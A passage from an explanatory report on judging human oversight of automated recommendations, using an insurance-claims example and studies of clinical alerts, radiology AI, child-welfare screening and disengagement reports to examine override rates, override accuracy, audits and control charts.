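The fall from 8% to 4% mentioned earlier could mean that the system improved or that assessors missed more of its errors. Suppose the system was wrong on 700 claims, and assessors made 800 overrides, 500 of them right. A quarter later they make 400 overrides, 250 of them right. If the vendor has improved the system and it is wrong on only 350 claims, the assessors have missed 100 errors, and the missed-error share is 1.0%. If the system is still wrong on 700, they have missed 450, and the share is 4.7%. Override accuracy is 62.5% before the fall and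 in both cases after it, so it doesn't show whether the system improved.

An override rate that has always been low is ambiguous in the same way, and the missed-error share again shows which explanation is right. *Human in the loop*, by the risk-management vendor Kovrr, suggests reading a low rate alongside review time, and treats very few overrides combined with very short reviews as the strongest available sign that a control has stopped working. That combination is a sensible reason to look more closely, but it isn't proof, since a reviewer may need only ten seconds for a windscreen claim.

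When the override rate is high, the first figure to check is override accuracy, the share of overrides that are right. Overrides reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of them are right. Suppose assessors reverse 2,000 of 10,000 recommendations. If 1,400 of those overrides are right, the system is making many errors and the assessors are catching a lot of them. If only 750 are right, the assessors have removed 750 errors and added 1,250, and the office would do better by accepting every recommendation.

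Assessors with an override accuracy below 50% may still be doing better than guessing. The system is wrong 10% of the time at launch, so people who reversed its recommendations at random would be right only 10% of the time. An assessor with an override accuracy of 40% clearly has some ability to tell good recommendations from bad, but acts on too many weak suspicions. A higher bar for overriding would probably help that assessor more than another course on how the system works.

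A rising override rate may mean that the system has got worse and staff have noticed, or that one embarrassing mistake has made them wary of everything it recommends. Override accuracy would usually rise in the first case and fall in the second. Timing also helps distinguish them. Lee proposes comparing reliance before and after people see the system fail, to see whether they change their behaviour on later cases or only on the one that went wrong. If overrides of storm claims jump for a week after a widely discussed error and then return to normal, the staff probably haven't changed their general view of the system.

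Some overrides have little to do with what anyone thinks of the system. An assessor may phone the plumber and learn something that was never in the file. A manager may pay a doubtful £80 claim because disputing it would cost more. If either kind of override became more common, the override rate would rise and no change to the system would bring it back down, so it is worth giving each kind a reason code.

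### Do the fixed bands have any support?

Practitioner guides often give an acceptable range for the override rate. Standard Intelligence's *Operational oversight*, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, recommends investigating a rate persistently below 2% to 3% where the system is known to be imperfect, because operators may be approving recommendations without reviewing them. It says a rate above 20% to 30% may mean that the recommendations are poorly suited to the work. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* sets the lower warning level at 5%, but adds that a low rate may mean the system is accurate.

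Neither guide cites a study for its numbers. An older range comes from American prisons, where staff score prisoners on a form to set their custody level and can then choose a different level. *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide published by the US National Institute of Corrections, gives 5% to 15% as the general standard for such discretionary overrides. Its executive summary gives no evidence for this range. The range may well reflect long experience with these forms, but there is no obvious reason it should suit an insurance office.

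Simple arithmetic can test the bands. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derived the range of final accuracy possible for a given system and override rate. The final error rate can't be lower than the difference between the system's error rate and the override rate, and in the cases below it can be as high as their sum.

| System's error rate | Override rate | Reading under the bands | Possible final error rate |
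|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Suspiciously low | 0% to 4% |
| 10% | 4% | Suspiciously low | 6% to 14% |
| 10% | 12% | Normal | 2% to 22% |
| 10% | 25% | Suspiciously high | 15% to 35% |
| 30% | 25% | Suspiciously high | 5% to 55% |

The warning for a low override rate is a false alarm if the system is wrong 2% of the time and assessors catch every error. It is justified if the system is wrong 10% of the time and assessors reverse only 4% of its decisions, because they must be missing at least 6 errors in every 100 claims. A "normal" override rate of 12% can occur whether the final decisions are excellent or terrible.

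At the high end, the band can lead the office to look for the wrong problem. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and assessors reverse 25% of its recommendations, at least 15% of the final decisions will be wrong, so the assessors must be making the results worse. More generally, people can't improve on a system if they override it more than twice as often as it is wrong. A manager who took the 25% as evidence of a poor system would call the vendor, when the problem is the office's own assessors. If the system were wrong 30% of the time, however, excellent assessors could reverse the same 25% of its recommendations.

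Schoeffer and colleagues also re-analysed two published experiments on whether explanations help people use AI advice. In one, by Liu and colleagues, the AI was right 67.4% of the time. Participants who saw static explanations overrode 14.1% of its recommendations, well inside all of these bands. Most of those overrides were wrong, so final accuracy fell to 61.5%. In the other experiment, participants without explanations overrode 40.4% of recommendations, far outside the bands, and raised accuracy from 57.1% to 59.5%. An alarm from the upper band would have been justified by the AI's low accuracy, but wrong as a judgement on the participants.

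Matching the override rate to the system's error rate isn't enough either. In the second experiment, one group saw explanations that highlighted gendered features. They overrode 43.5% of recommendations from an AI that was wrong 42.9% of the time, yet their final accuracy was 58.0%, lower than that of the group that overrode less.

The best argument for fixed bands is that they take no effort and catch extremes. If the system is known to be wrong about one time in ten and an assessor has accepted 500 recommendations in a row, something is clearly wrong, even without an audit. But that conclusion depends on knowing the error rate, which comes from checking accepted claims, and those checks give the office better figures than the band. ThinkTech also suggests comparing the override rate with a baseline from the launch period, when reviewers were more alert. This is better than a universal number,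 but it would not have revealed the decline in the two-quarter example, where the rate matched its baseline exactly.

In their guide, Hardyman and Austin expect about half of discretionary overrides to move prisoners to a lower custody level and half to a higher one. The office needn't expect an even split, but it should check which way its overrides go. If 1,100 of its 1,200 overrides change "reject" to "pay", the system may be too strict or the assessors too generous, and reviewing a sample of those 1,100 files will show which.

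### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, but they disagree on how to measure it. Raees and Papangelis (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026) started with 729 search results and found 22 studies that measured it objectively, which they sorted into three competing views of the concept. They stress that agreement with an AI isn't evidence of appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will be right most of the time without telling good advice from bad.

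*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds similar variety in how researchers measure reliance. Some report reliance on good advice and on bad advice separately, while others add the two together, take their ratio or treat them as a two-dimensional measure. Others look only at whether people with AI make better decisions than people without it.

The choice of measure matters, as the two quarters at the office show.

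| Measure | Launch quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance slope | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| *d′* | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Quality of reliance, *Q* | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Errors removed, net of errors added | 200 | 400 |

Lee's reliance slope is the share of right recommendations that people accept minus the share of wrong ones they accept, or *h* − *f*. The slope and *d′*, the measure of discrimination introduced with seeded cases, both fall sharply. This indicates that assessors in the later quarter were worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

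*Q*, proposed by Schoeffer and colleagues, places the final accuracy on a scale from 0, the worst result possible with that system and that amount of overriding, to 1, the best. At launch, between 2% and 22% of final decisions could have been wrong, and 8% were, so *Q* is (22 − 8) ÷ (22 − 2) = 0.70. In the later quarter, the range was 4% to 28% and 12% were wrong, so *Q* is (28 − 12) ÷ (28 − 4) = 0.67. *Q* barely changes because the whole range has shifted towards more errors. Schoeffer and colleagues designed it to be independent of the AI's accuracy so that researchers can compare studies, which makes it a poor way for an office to detect that its system is deteriorating.

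*Q* also measures different things at launch and in the later quarter. For the override rates in this example, it equals the catch rate when overrides outnumber the system's errors, as at launch, and override accuracy when they don't. The office would be comparing a 70% catch rate with 67% override accuracy.

The measures so far need only the recommendation, the final decision and the right answer. Other measures also use the person's first view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies these measures to cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. If the person was right and the AI wrong, keeping the first view is correct self-reliance and abandoning it is over-reliance. If the person was wrong and the AI right, switching is correct AI reliance. When the two agreed from the start, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the AI.

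Suppose assessors at the office recorded a first view on 500 claims, and the system was wrong on 50 of them. The assessors' first view was right on 40 of those 50, and they kept it on 32 of those 40. On the 450 claims where the system was right, the assessors were initially wrong on 45 and switched to the right answer on 30. So they resisted bad advice 80% of the time and took good advice 67% of the time. These percentages are based on only 85 of the 500 claims, because the first view matched the system's recommendation on the other 415.

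The office can then see the good that the system does. The ordinary log would show 47 overrides on these claims, 32 of them correct. It wouldn't show the 30 claims that assessors would have got wrong without the system, because it records those as acceptances.

First views also show which errors were avoidable. Of the 500 claims, 33 end in wrong decisions. In 23 of them, either the assessor's first view or the system was right, and the assessor went with the wrong one. Lee calls the share of such cases "regret", here 4.6% of all claims. In the other 10, both were wrong, so choosing differently between them would not have helped.

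It is less clear how far the published research applies to an office like this. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 20 had participants decide, see the advice and decide again. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many workplaces show the recommendation along with the case, and that people who have written down a first answer may stick to it. Results from the office's 500 claims would have the same weakness.

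### When the rate becomes a target

A manager who wants to demonstrate human oversight might ask assessors to override at least 15% of recommendations. At launch they override 12%, so they need 300 more overrides a quarter. They have already reversed the recommendations they doubted, so the extra 300 must come from those they would have accepted. If they pick these more or less at random, about 10 overrides will correct an error and 290 will create one. The office will meet its target, but wrong decisions will rise from 800 to about 1,080.

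This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. In *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) warn of the same effect for a related figure, how much clinicians edit AI-written notes. They advise against using this figure alone to manage performance, because a doctor may sign a note unchanged although it contains an error, or rewrite one that was fine.

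Override accuracy is no better as a target, because assessors can raise it by overriding only when the mistake is obvious. If they make 200 overrides and 190 are right, override accuracy rises from 58% to 95%. But they miss 810 of the system's 1,000 errors, and the total number of wrong decisions rises from 800 to 820.

A target that doesn't mention overrides can still affect how often assessors override. If accepting a claim takes four minutes and overriding it takes fifteen, because of the reason code and the letter, each override puts an assessor nearly three claims behind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a principle of human oversight that overriding should not harm anyone's career under a throughput metric. At the office, that could mean giving extra time credit for every override, whether or not it later proves right. The credit should roughly match the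 extra work, because too much would give assessors a reason to override too often.

The office can instead set goals for the final error rate, measured on claims that auditors draw at random and decide blind. Assessors can't easily improve that rate without deciding claims better, though it also depends on how good the system is, which they can't control. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean desirable oversight, and recommends combining correction rates with qualitative reviews of cases. Reading twenty overridden files with the assessors who handled them would soon show whether they had been filling a quota.

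### Splitting the rate

An office-wide override rate can average together very different groups of claims. Suppose the 12% at launch comes from 180 overrides on 6,000 windscreen claims and 1,020 on 4,000 water-damage claims. The windscreen rate is 3%, which looks suspiciously low under ThinkTech's band, and the water-damage rate is 25.5%, which looks suspiciously high under Standard Intelligence's. If the system is wrong on 100 of the windscreen claims and 900 of the water-damage claims, neither rate is surprising. The overall rate doesn't show the useful finding, that the system gets more than a fifth of water-damage claims wrong.

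Standard Intelligence also recommends comparing overrides of high-confidence and low-confidence recommendations. If the system's confidence score is informative, assessors should find less to correct when it is high. If they override 12% of recommendations whether the stated confidence is 60% or 95%, they may be ignoring the score, perhaps because it is in small grey type at the bottom of the screen, or they may have learned that it is uninformative. The audit can distinguish these two explanations by showing whether the system is right more often when it is more confident.

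Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest that hospitals split override rates by specialty, ward, seniority and professional role. If a senior specialist overrides most alerts and a junior doctor accepts most of them, their average rate may look unremarkable. Yet the alerts may be too crude for the specialist, and the junior doctor may need training or may be relying on the system too much. Kirchhoff and colleagues have no data on how well splitting the rates works, but a hospital probably could not spot either problem from the average.

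Senior assessors at the office probably receive harder claims, so a higher override rate among them may reflect the difficulty of the claims rather than how the assessors work. Comparing seniors and juniors on the same kind of claim partly corrects for this, but randomly assigning both groups claims from the same queue for a few weeks corrects for it better.

Splitting the audit by assessor soon leaves too few cases to measure each person's accuracy reliably. With 20 assessors, an audit of 300 overrides and 400 acceptances covers about 15 overrides and 20 acceptances each. An assessor who was right in 9 of 15 overrides has an override accuracy of 60%, with a 95% range from about 32% to 84%. Twenty acceptances would contain less than one error on average, which is too few to give a useful missed-error share for one person.

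Even people who can't tell good advice from bad can appear to improve on the system by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the odds for such a person handling 100 cases with an AI that is right 60% of the time. If the person overrides 5% of the recommendations, there is a 31.4% chance that the final decisions will be more accurate than the AI's, because only three of the five overrides need to be correct.

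The individual override rate doesn't have this problem, because the log covers every claim. The office can use the rate to choose whose files to read first, and pool the audit results by team or over a year before drawing conclusions about anyone's judgement.

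## How good human overrides are in practice

When an assessor at the insurance office reverses a recommendation, the probability that the system was wrong depends on how often it is wrong overall and how much more readily assessors reverse wrong recommendations than right ones. At launch, they reversed 70% of the wrong recommendations and 5.6% of the right ones, so an override was 12.6 times as likely when the system was wrong. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly an override indicates an error. Before an assessor reviewed a case, the odds that the system was wrong were 1 to 9. An override multiplied those odds by 12.6, raising them to 1.4 to 1, which is equivalent to the override accuracy of 58%.

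The same assessors, with the same habits, would be right in only 11% of their overrides on a kind of claim where the system is wrong 1% of the time, but in 84% on a kind where it is wrong 30% of the time. If people reverse right and wrong recommendations equally often, an override is no evidence that the system was wrong.

Most field studies report how often people override the system and what share of those overrides experts approved. That isn't enough to calculate the ratio, but some of the studies report nearly enough.

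### Alerts that doctors dismiss

The longest record of overrides comes from prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may show an alert, for example that the drug interacts with another one the patient takes. The doctor then either changes the order or overrides the alert. A 2006 systematic review, cited in *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an average override rate of 90%. A newer meta-analysis, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), which is still an unreviewed preprint, found an average of 79.8%. Rates in its individual studies ranged from 55.4%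 to 95.7%, so neither average is a good guide to any particular hospital.

These rates are much higher than the office's 12%, but they count only the orders that set off a warning. The 2024 review also estimated that the software produced an alert 13% of the time. If that is a share of prescriptions, doctors overrode the software on about 12% of all prescriptions (0.13 × 0.90).

How often doctors were right to override alerts varies even more. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which experts judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. The experts, usually pharmacists or doctors, checked the patient's chart and the stated reason against criteria they had agreed beforehand. They rarely disagreed, but they were all applying the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that their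 judgments were correct.

How good overrides are depends greatly on the type of alert. The first three rows of the table below come from a single study that Poly and colleagues include. The last row comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which examined warnings about drugs and doses that are risky for patients with weak kidneys.

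| Alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 51.9% | 98.0% |
| Drug allergy | 81.9% | 96.5% |
| Drug interaction | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| Kidney function | 78.2% | 29.4% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but experts approved nearly all of the allergy overrides and fewer than a third of the kidney overrides.

A high share of appropriate overrides may also reflect the quality of the alerts more than the doctors' judgment. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers considered only 28 of 382 alerts clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so alerts in general are probably relevant more often. Still, a doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right 93% of the time. Those overrides would have had a likelihood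 ratio of 1, because the doctor would have dismissed relevant and irrelevant alerts at the same rate.

How researchers choose the overrides they examine can also affect the result. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68.2% of 496 overridden interaction alerts were appropriately overridden. The sample was eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so it describes heavy overriders better than the typical override. In the kidney study, the heaviest overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts and were right to do so slightly less often than their colleagues.

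Few studies have tracked what happened to patients afterwards. Only 5 of the 23 studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues looked at harm from drugs, and all 5 linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. Only 5 of the 44 studies reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues reported clinical outcomes.

### Disagreements with newer AI tools

Override rates appear to be lower for predictive AI than for older alerts. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, and override rates ranged from 12% to 38% in the four that reported them. Four studies are too few to show that AI alerts are better, and lower rates could also mean that clinicians check them less.

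Some alerts don't require an answer, so clinicians can ignore them without leaving an override in the log. In a study described in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, 180 nurses and 107 other providers assessed 362 alerts from an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the other providers said an alert had changed how they managed the patient.

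The best recent evidence on who is right when people and AI disagree comes from radiology. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared radiologists' reports on 650 scans with the findings of an AI tool that looks for nodules, small growths that are occasionally cancerous. The two differed in some way on 546 scans (84%), and on 340 of those the difference concerned a nodule that could affect the patient's care. A senior radiologist reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original report in all but two.

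Taken at face value, that is an override accuracy of 99.6%. However, the only reviewer was the senior radiologist, one of the paper's three authors, who could see both the report and the AI's findings. The comparison also didn't use later scans or biopsies. A blind review might well have favoured the radiologists too, since the tool seems to have performed poorly, but probably by less than 544 to 2.

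A much larger British trial shows what later outcomes can add. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays taken at five hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. It found that moving suspicious X-rays up the queue did not speed up diagnosis. The researchers also recorded disagreements between the AI and the radiology report, and followed patients until June 2025, by which time 558 had been diagnosed with lung cancer.

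| Radiology report | AI result | Cancers | Median days from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

Of the 75 patients with cancer for whom the AI and the radiology report disagreed, the AI had found something abnormal in 53 and the report in 22. This doesn't mean that radiologists should have deferred to the AI, because on the X-rays that experts later reviewed, they rejected 11,284 of the AI's findings of an opacity (a pale area on the lung) and confirmed 7,931. A radiologist who dismissed one of those findings was therefore more likely to be right than wrong, but some of the mistakes delayed a cancer diagnosis by months. A normal report on a flagged X-ray was also not necessarily a deliberate override, because the radiologist may not have considered the AI's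 result.

The trial also shows that expert review can fall short. Experts examined 26,505 of the 28,261 disagreements and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which seems to include 1,756 disagreements nobody reviewed.) They found nothing that needed action in the other 21,511, but 57 lung cancers were later found in that group. Some of those tumours may have been invisible on the X-ray, in which case the experts made no mistake. But an audit that relied only on the experts' verdicts would have recorded all 57 cases as needing no action.

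Outside radiology, *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where clinicians had advice from a large language model. Reviewers identified actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. The clinicians therefore kept 42% of the harmful recommendations out of the notes. This is the closest figure here to a catch rate from everyday work with a language model, but it is imperfect because a recommendation in the notes may never have reached the patient. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious harm that the investigators attributed to the system. The trial measured the combined effect of good and bad advice, so its results are compatible with clinicians missing more than half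 of the bad advice.

### Screeners who saw the wrong score

A computing fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed an unusually direct test of whether people notice when a system is wrong. In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each report of suspected neglect or abuse from 1 to 20. Staff decide whether to investigate, but if the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it. For some time, the database wrongly supplied zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with staff's decisions up to December 2017.

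Staff clearly used the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases. But they also overrode it, especially when its flags were false. They chose not to investigate 43% of the cases that it marked as mandatory only because of the fault, compared with 34% of all the cases it marked as mandatory.

This is often good news for human oversight, and the paper presents it that way. But an override of a mandatory flag was weak evidence that the particular flag was false, because overrides were only about 1.3 times as likely on a false flag as on the average flag. If one flag in ten had been false, an override would have raised the chance that a particular flag was false from 10% to about 13%. Staff had many reasons unrelated to the score for closing a flagged case, such as a recent investigation of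 the same family or a shortage of investigators.

Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The outcomes of these investigations support their judgement. After a social worker visited, the county provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the other cases in the same score range. This comparison covers only families that staff chose to investigate, so it can't show how many children they overlooked.

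In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differed from the score the model would have given with correct inputs. Even a score based on correct inputs may have been inaccurate for the child. The study therefore measures how well staff compensated for a data fault, which is easier to notice than a subtle flaw in a model if the correct data are on the next screen.

Research on judges suggests that people also notice errors more readily in one direction than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a Maryland study in which human mistakes had led to incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The same paper cites Albright's 2019 working paper on bail in Kentucky, which found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black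 defendants than for white ones. An auditor who looked only at the total override rate would miss both patterns.

An insurance office should calculate separately how much weight to give overrides that change "reject" to "pay" and those that change "pay" to "reject". Paying pleases the claimant and ends the matter, while rejecting leads to a difficult letter and perhaps an appeal. Assessors probably need stronger evidence before they change a decision to "reject", which would make those overrides rarer and more often right.

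### What helps people override well

The most obvious advantage a person can have is information that the system lacks. Allegheny's staff had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which had the correct history even while the tool was using zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and the time to use it were key reasons for the good results.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts warning that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of some anti-inflammatory painkillers. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such drugs before, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. Override rates also ranged from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology, and differences in patients' histories may explain part of that gap.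 A doctor who knows that a patient has tolerated the drug for years has a sensible reason to continue it, although the patient could still come to harm later. These overrides mainly show that the alert did not take the patient's history into account.

Experience helps too, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* compared doctors in Singapore with an AI system on the same mammograms. Where they disagreed, consultants were right 45% of the time, senior trainees 37% and junior trainees 33%. Even the consultants would have done slightly better on those images by always accepting the AI's answer. Most of the AI's advantage came from cancers the doctors had missed.

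In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bone disease, the radiologists were right in 76 of the 86 cases where at least five of the seven contradicted the AI. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes, and the AI was working on an unusual group of patients. The office could try something similar by asking two more assessors for independent opinions on doubtful overrides, at least for large claims.

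Allegheny's staff had also learned to assess calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. An insurance office could test this among its own assessors by comparing the override accuracy of those who joined before and after its tool was launched, on the same kinds of claim.

Many of the people in these studies would have waited a long time for feedback, which makes it hard to improve. In the British X-ray trial, half of the patients with a normal report and an abnormal AI result waited more than 106 days for their cancer diagnosis. Unless the hospital traces each diagnosis back to the original X-ray, the radiologist who reported it may never learn of the cancer. Doctors who override kidney alerts can also miss out on feedback, because the harm may develop slowly and another doctor may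 treat it. An insurance office can give feedback sooner by sending assessors the audit results for their overrides within a few weeks, including the ones they got right.

People also need to feel free to disagree with the AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used AI to look for bleeding in the brain. Only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, which suggests that radiologists would override it almost by default. Yet 32.3% felt legally vulnerable when overriding it, and 30.8% said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. A radiologist might therefore accept a flag they believe is false because overriding it would look bad in court if they turned out to be wrong. The survey did not observe actual decisions,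 but its results are a reason to ask assessors privately about recommendations they accepted against their better judgement.

### Reversals that become public evidence

Organisations usually don't make their internal overrides public, but two kinds of reversal regularly become public, and people often conclude more from them than they should.

Critics of automated insurance denials cite the share that insurers reverse on appeal, but that share can differ widely from the share of all denials that were wrong. In the earlier example, 60 of 1,500 rejected claimants appealed and 30 won, a reversal rate of 50%. Those 30 wins show that at least 2% of the rejections were wrong. If the other 30 appellants deserved to lose, the true figure could be as high as 98%, because nobody has examined the 1,440 unchallenged rejections. If an auditor drew 150 of those at random and found 9 wrong, that would suggest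 about 86 wrong rejections among the 1,440. Adding the 30 reversed on appeal gives 116, or roughly 8% of the 1,500.

An appeal can succeed even when the system made no mistake with the information it had. For example, a claimant may win by sending a plumber's report that was missing from the original file. The office should correct the decision either way, but record whether the appeal succeeded on the original file or on new evidence. If most appeals succeed on new evidence, asking for that evidence at the start will probably help more than changing the system.

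The other public record comes from self-driving cars. Companies testing them in California have for years reported disengagements, in which the safety driver takes control or the software hands it back. Newspapers have used miles per disengagement to rank the companies. But these reports have the selective labels problem too, because when a driver takes over near a cyclist, nobody can see whether the car would have hit the cyclist or braked a second later.

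Disengagement rates also depend on where a company drives and what it tells its drivers. A company testing in a crowded city centre could have better software than one testing on quiet suburban roads and still report more disengagements per mile. So could a company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and a public ranking would penalise it for that sensible instruction. To learn whether a takeover was needed, engineers can replay the moments before it in a simulator and let the software continue, but the result depends on how realistically the simulator models cyclists and other road users.

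### Before using overrides as corrections

The vendor of the office's system may ask the office for its overrides, to use as expert corrections when training the next version. At launch, 500 of the 1,200 overrides were wrong, so 42% of those corrections would train the system to make new mistakes. Training on the final decisions for all 10,000 claims instead would lower the share of bad labels to 8%. But 300 of those 800 bad labels are the system's own errors that assessors accepted, and the new version would learn them as if an expert had confirmed them.

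Hospitals face a similar temptation with alerts. *Beyond Human Error* cites a 2024 review by Graafsma and colleagues, which found that machine-learning models trained on which alerts doctors had accepted could predict and suppress low-value ones. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Such a model could also silence an alert that matters. In the earlier table, doctors overrode kidney alerts more often than duplicate-drug alerts, but experts approved far fewer of the kidney overrides. A model that learned only from doctors' behaviour would therefore silence kidney alerts first.

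Reason codes can help separate useful labels from bad ones, but only if the codes are reasonably clear. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found 177 different override reasons across ten American sites. One site offered 3 and another 100, and many sites included reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions. A code such as "will monitor", the most common reason in several studies, records what the doctor plans to do but not whether the alert was wrong.

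Before training on an override, the office most needs to know whether the assessor disagreed with the system's reading of the file or had information from elsewhere. If the system misread an invoice, a corrected label can help the next version read it properly. If the assessor phoned the plumber, training on the same label would lead the system to pay claims with similar files, even though nothing in the file justified paying. The office could add the plumber's information to the file before training on the claim, or leave the claim out.

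The office should therefore run its blind audit on each kind of claim, and calculate the likelihood ratio for each direction of override, before treating any group of overrides as corrections. None of the studies described here covers insurance claims, so the office needs its own percentages. The auditors' decisions are the best training labels available, and they cover claims where the system's decision was accepted as well as those where it was overridden. The office should keep some of the audited claims out of the training data and use them to test the new version.

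The remaining overrides are still useful for deciding what to investigate. If assessors reverse 40 recommendations about leaking roofs in a month when they normally reverse 10, somebody should read those files, even if nobody yet knows whether the assessors were right. If the office suppresses a warning that assessors nearly always dismiss, it should still show the warning on a random 5% of the claims that trigger it and audit those claims, so that it can notice if the warning becomes accurate.

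## Detecting change between reviews

If the insurance office audits its claims once a quarter, a fault that starts the day after an audit can affect three months of decisions before anyone measures it. Hospitals are often in the same position. *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews because nobody yet sells a ready-made tool that tracks a model's performance continuously. The office can shorten the wait by watching figures that arrive sooner, but it needs a rule for telling a real change from an ordinary bad week.

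### What each signal misses

| Signal | Usual delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming claims | Same day | A new right answer for claims that look the same |
| Recommendations and stated confidence | Same day | Mistakes that the system makes confidently |
| Override rates and review times | Days | A decline in the system and the staff at the same time |
| Audited errors | Weeks | Rare errors, and errors that the auditors share |
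| Outcomes | Months or years | Cases whose outcome nobody sees |

Dolin and colleagues propose treating monitoring as a series of statistical tests. An analyst tests whether cases from the reference period and cases from recent weeks differ by more than chance would explain, first in their features and then in the system's performance. The test on features can run every day because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer for each case.

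With thousands of claims, however, such a test also detects differences that don't matter. If the share of claimants who file by phone rises from 50% one quarter to 52% the next, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time, yet the system may handle phone claims well. It is worse when the test misses a change that does matter. After a court ruling on damp damage, the incoming claims look the same as before, so the test detects no change even though many recommendations are now wrong.

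The system's outputs are just as quick to check. A jump in "reject" recommendations on the day of a software update is worth a call to the vendor, but the same jump during a wave of fraud could be the correct response. Hospitals faced this ambiguity during the first wave of COVID-19, when changes in patients and care altered the pattern of sepsis alerts. One hospital temporarily switched its alerts off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

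Override rates and review times are available early and add information about the staff. Audits and outcomes come later but are better evidence, because they show whether the staff or the system was right. The office therefore needs to know how much it can learn from the early signals.

### A weekly chart of the override rate

A control chart plots a figure over time together with limits that the figure should rarely cross if nothing has changed. The office handles about 770 claims a week, and at launch its staff overrode 12% of recommendations. The standard error, which measures how much the weekly rate varies by chance, is

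√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 770) = 1.17 percentage points.

By convention, the limits are three standard errors above and below the average, here 15.5% and 8.5%. A week with 66 to 119 overrides counts as ordinary. If nothing changes, the rate will cross a limit by chance about once in 370 weeks, or roughly every seven years.

In the two-quarter example, wrong final decisions rose by half while the override rate stayed at 12%, so the chart would almost certainly have raised no alarm. If the assessors had kept the habits they had at launch, the override rate would have risen to about 16%, and the chart would have had a 60% chance of raising an alarm each week.

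The chart can also raise an alarm when nobody's behaviour has changed. In the earlier example, the override rate was 3% on windscreen claims and 25.5% on water damage claims, which normally make up 40% of the total. In a wet week when water damage makes up 57% of claims, the expected override rate is 15.8%, just above the limit. Separate charts for the two kinds of claim would avoid this, but each would cover fewer claims and so have wider limits.

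### How many accepted claims to audit

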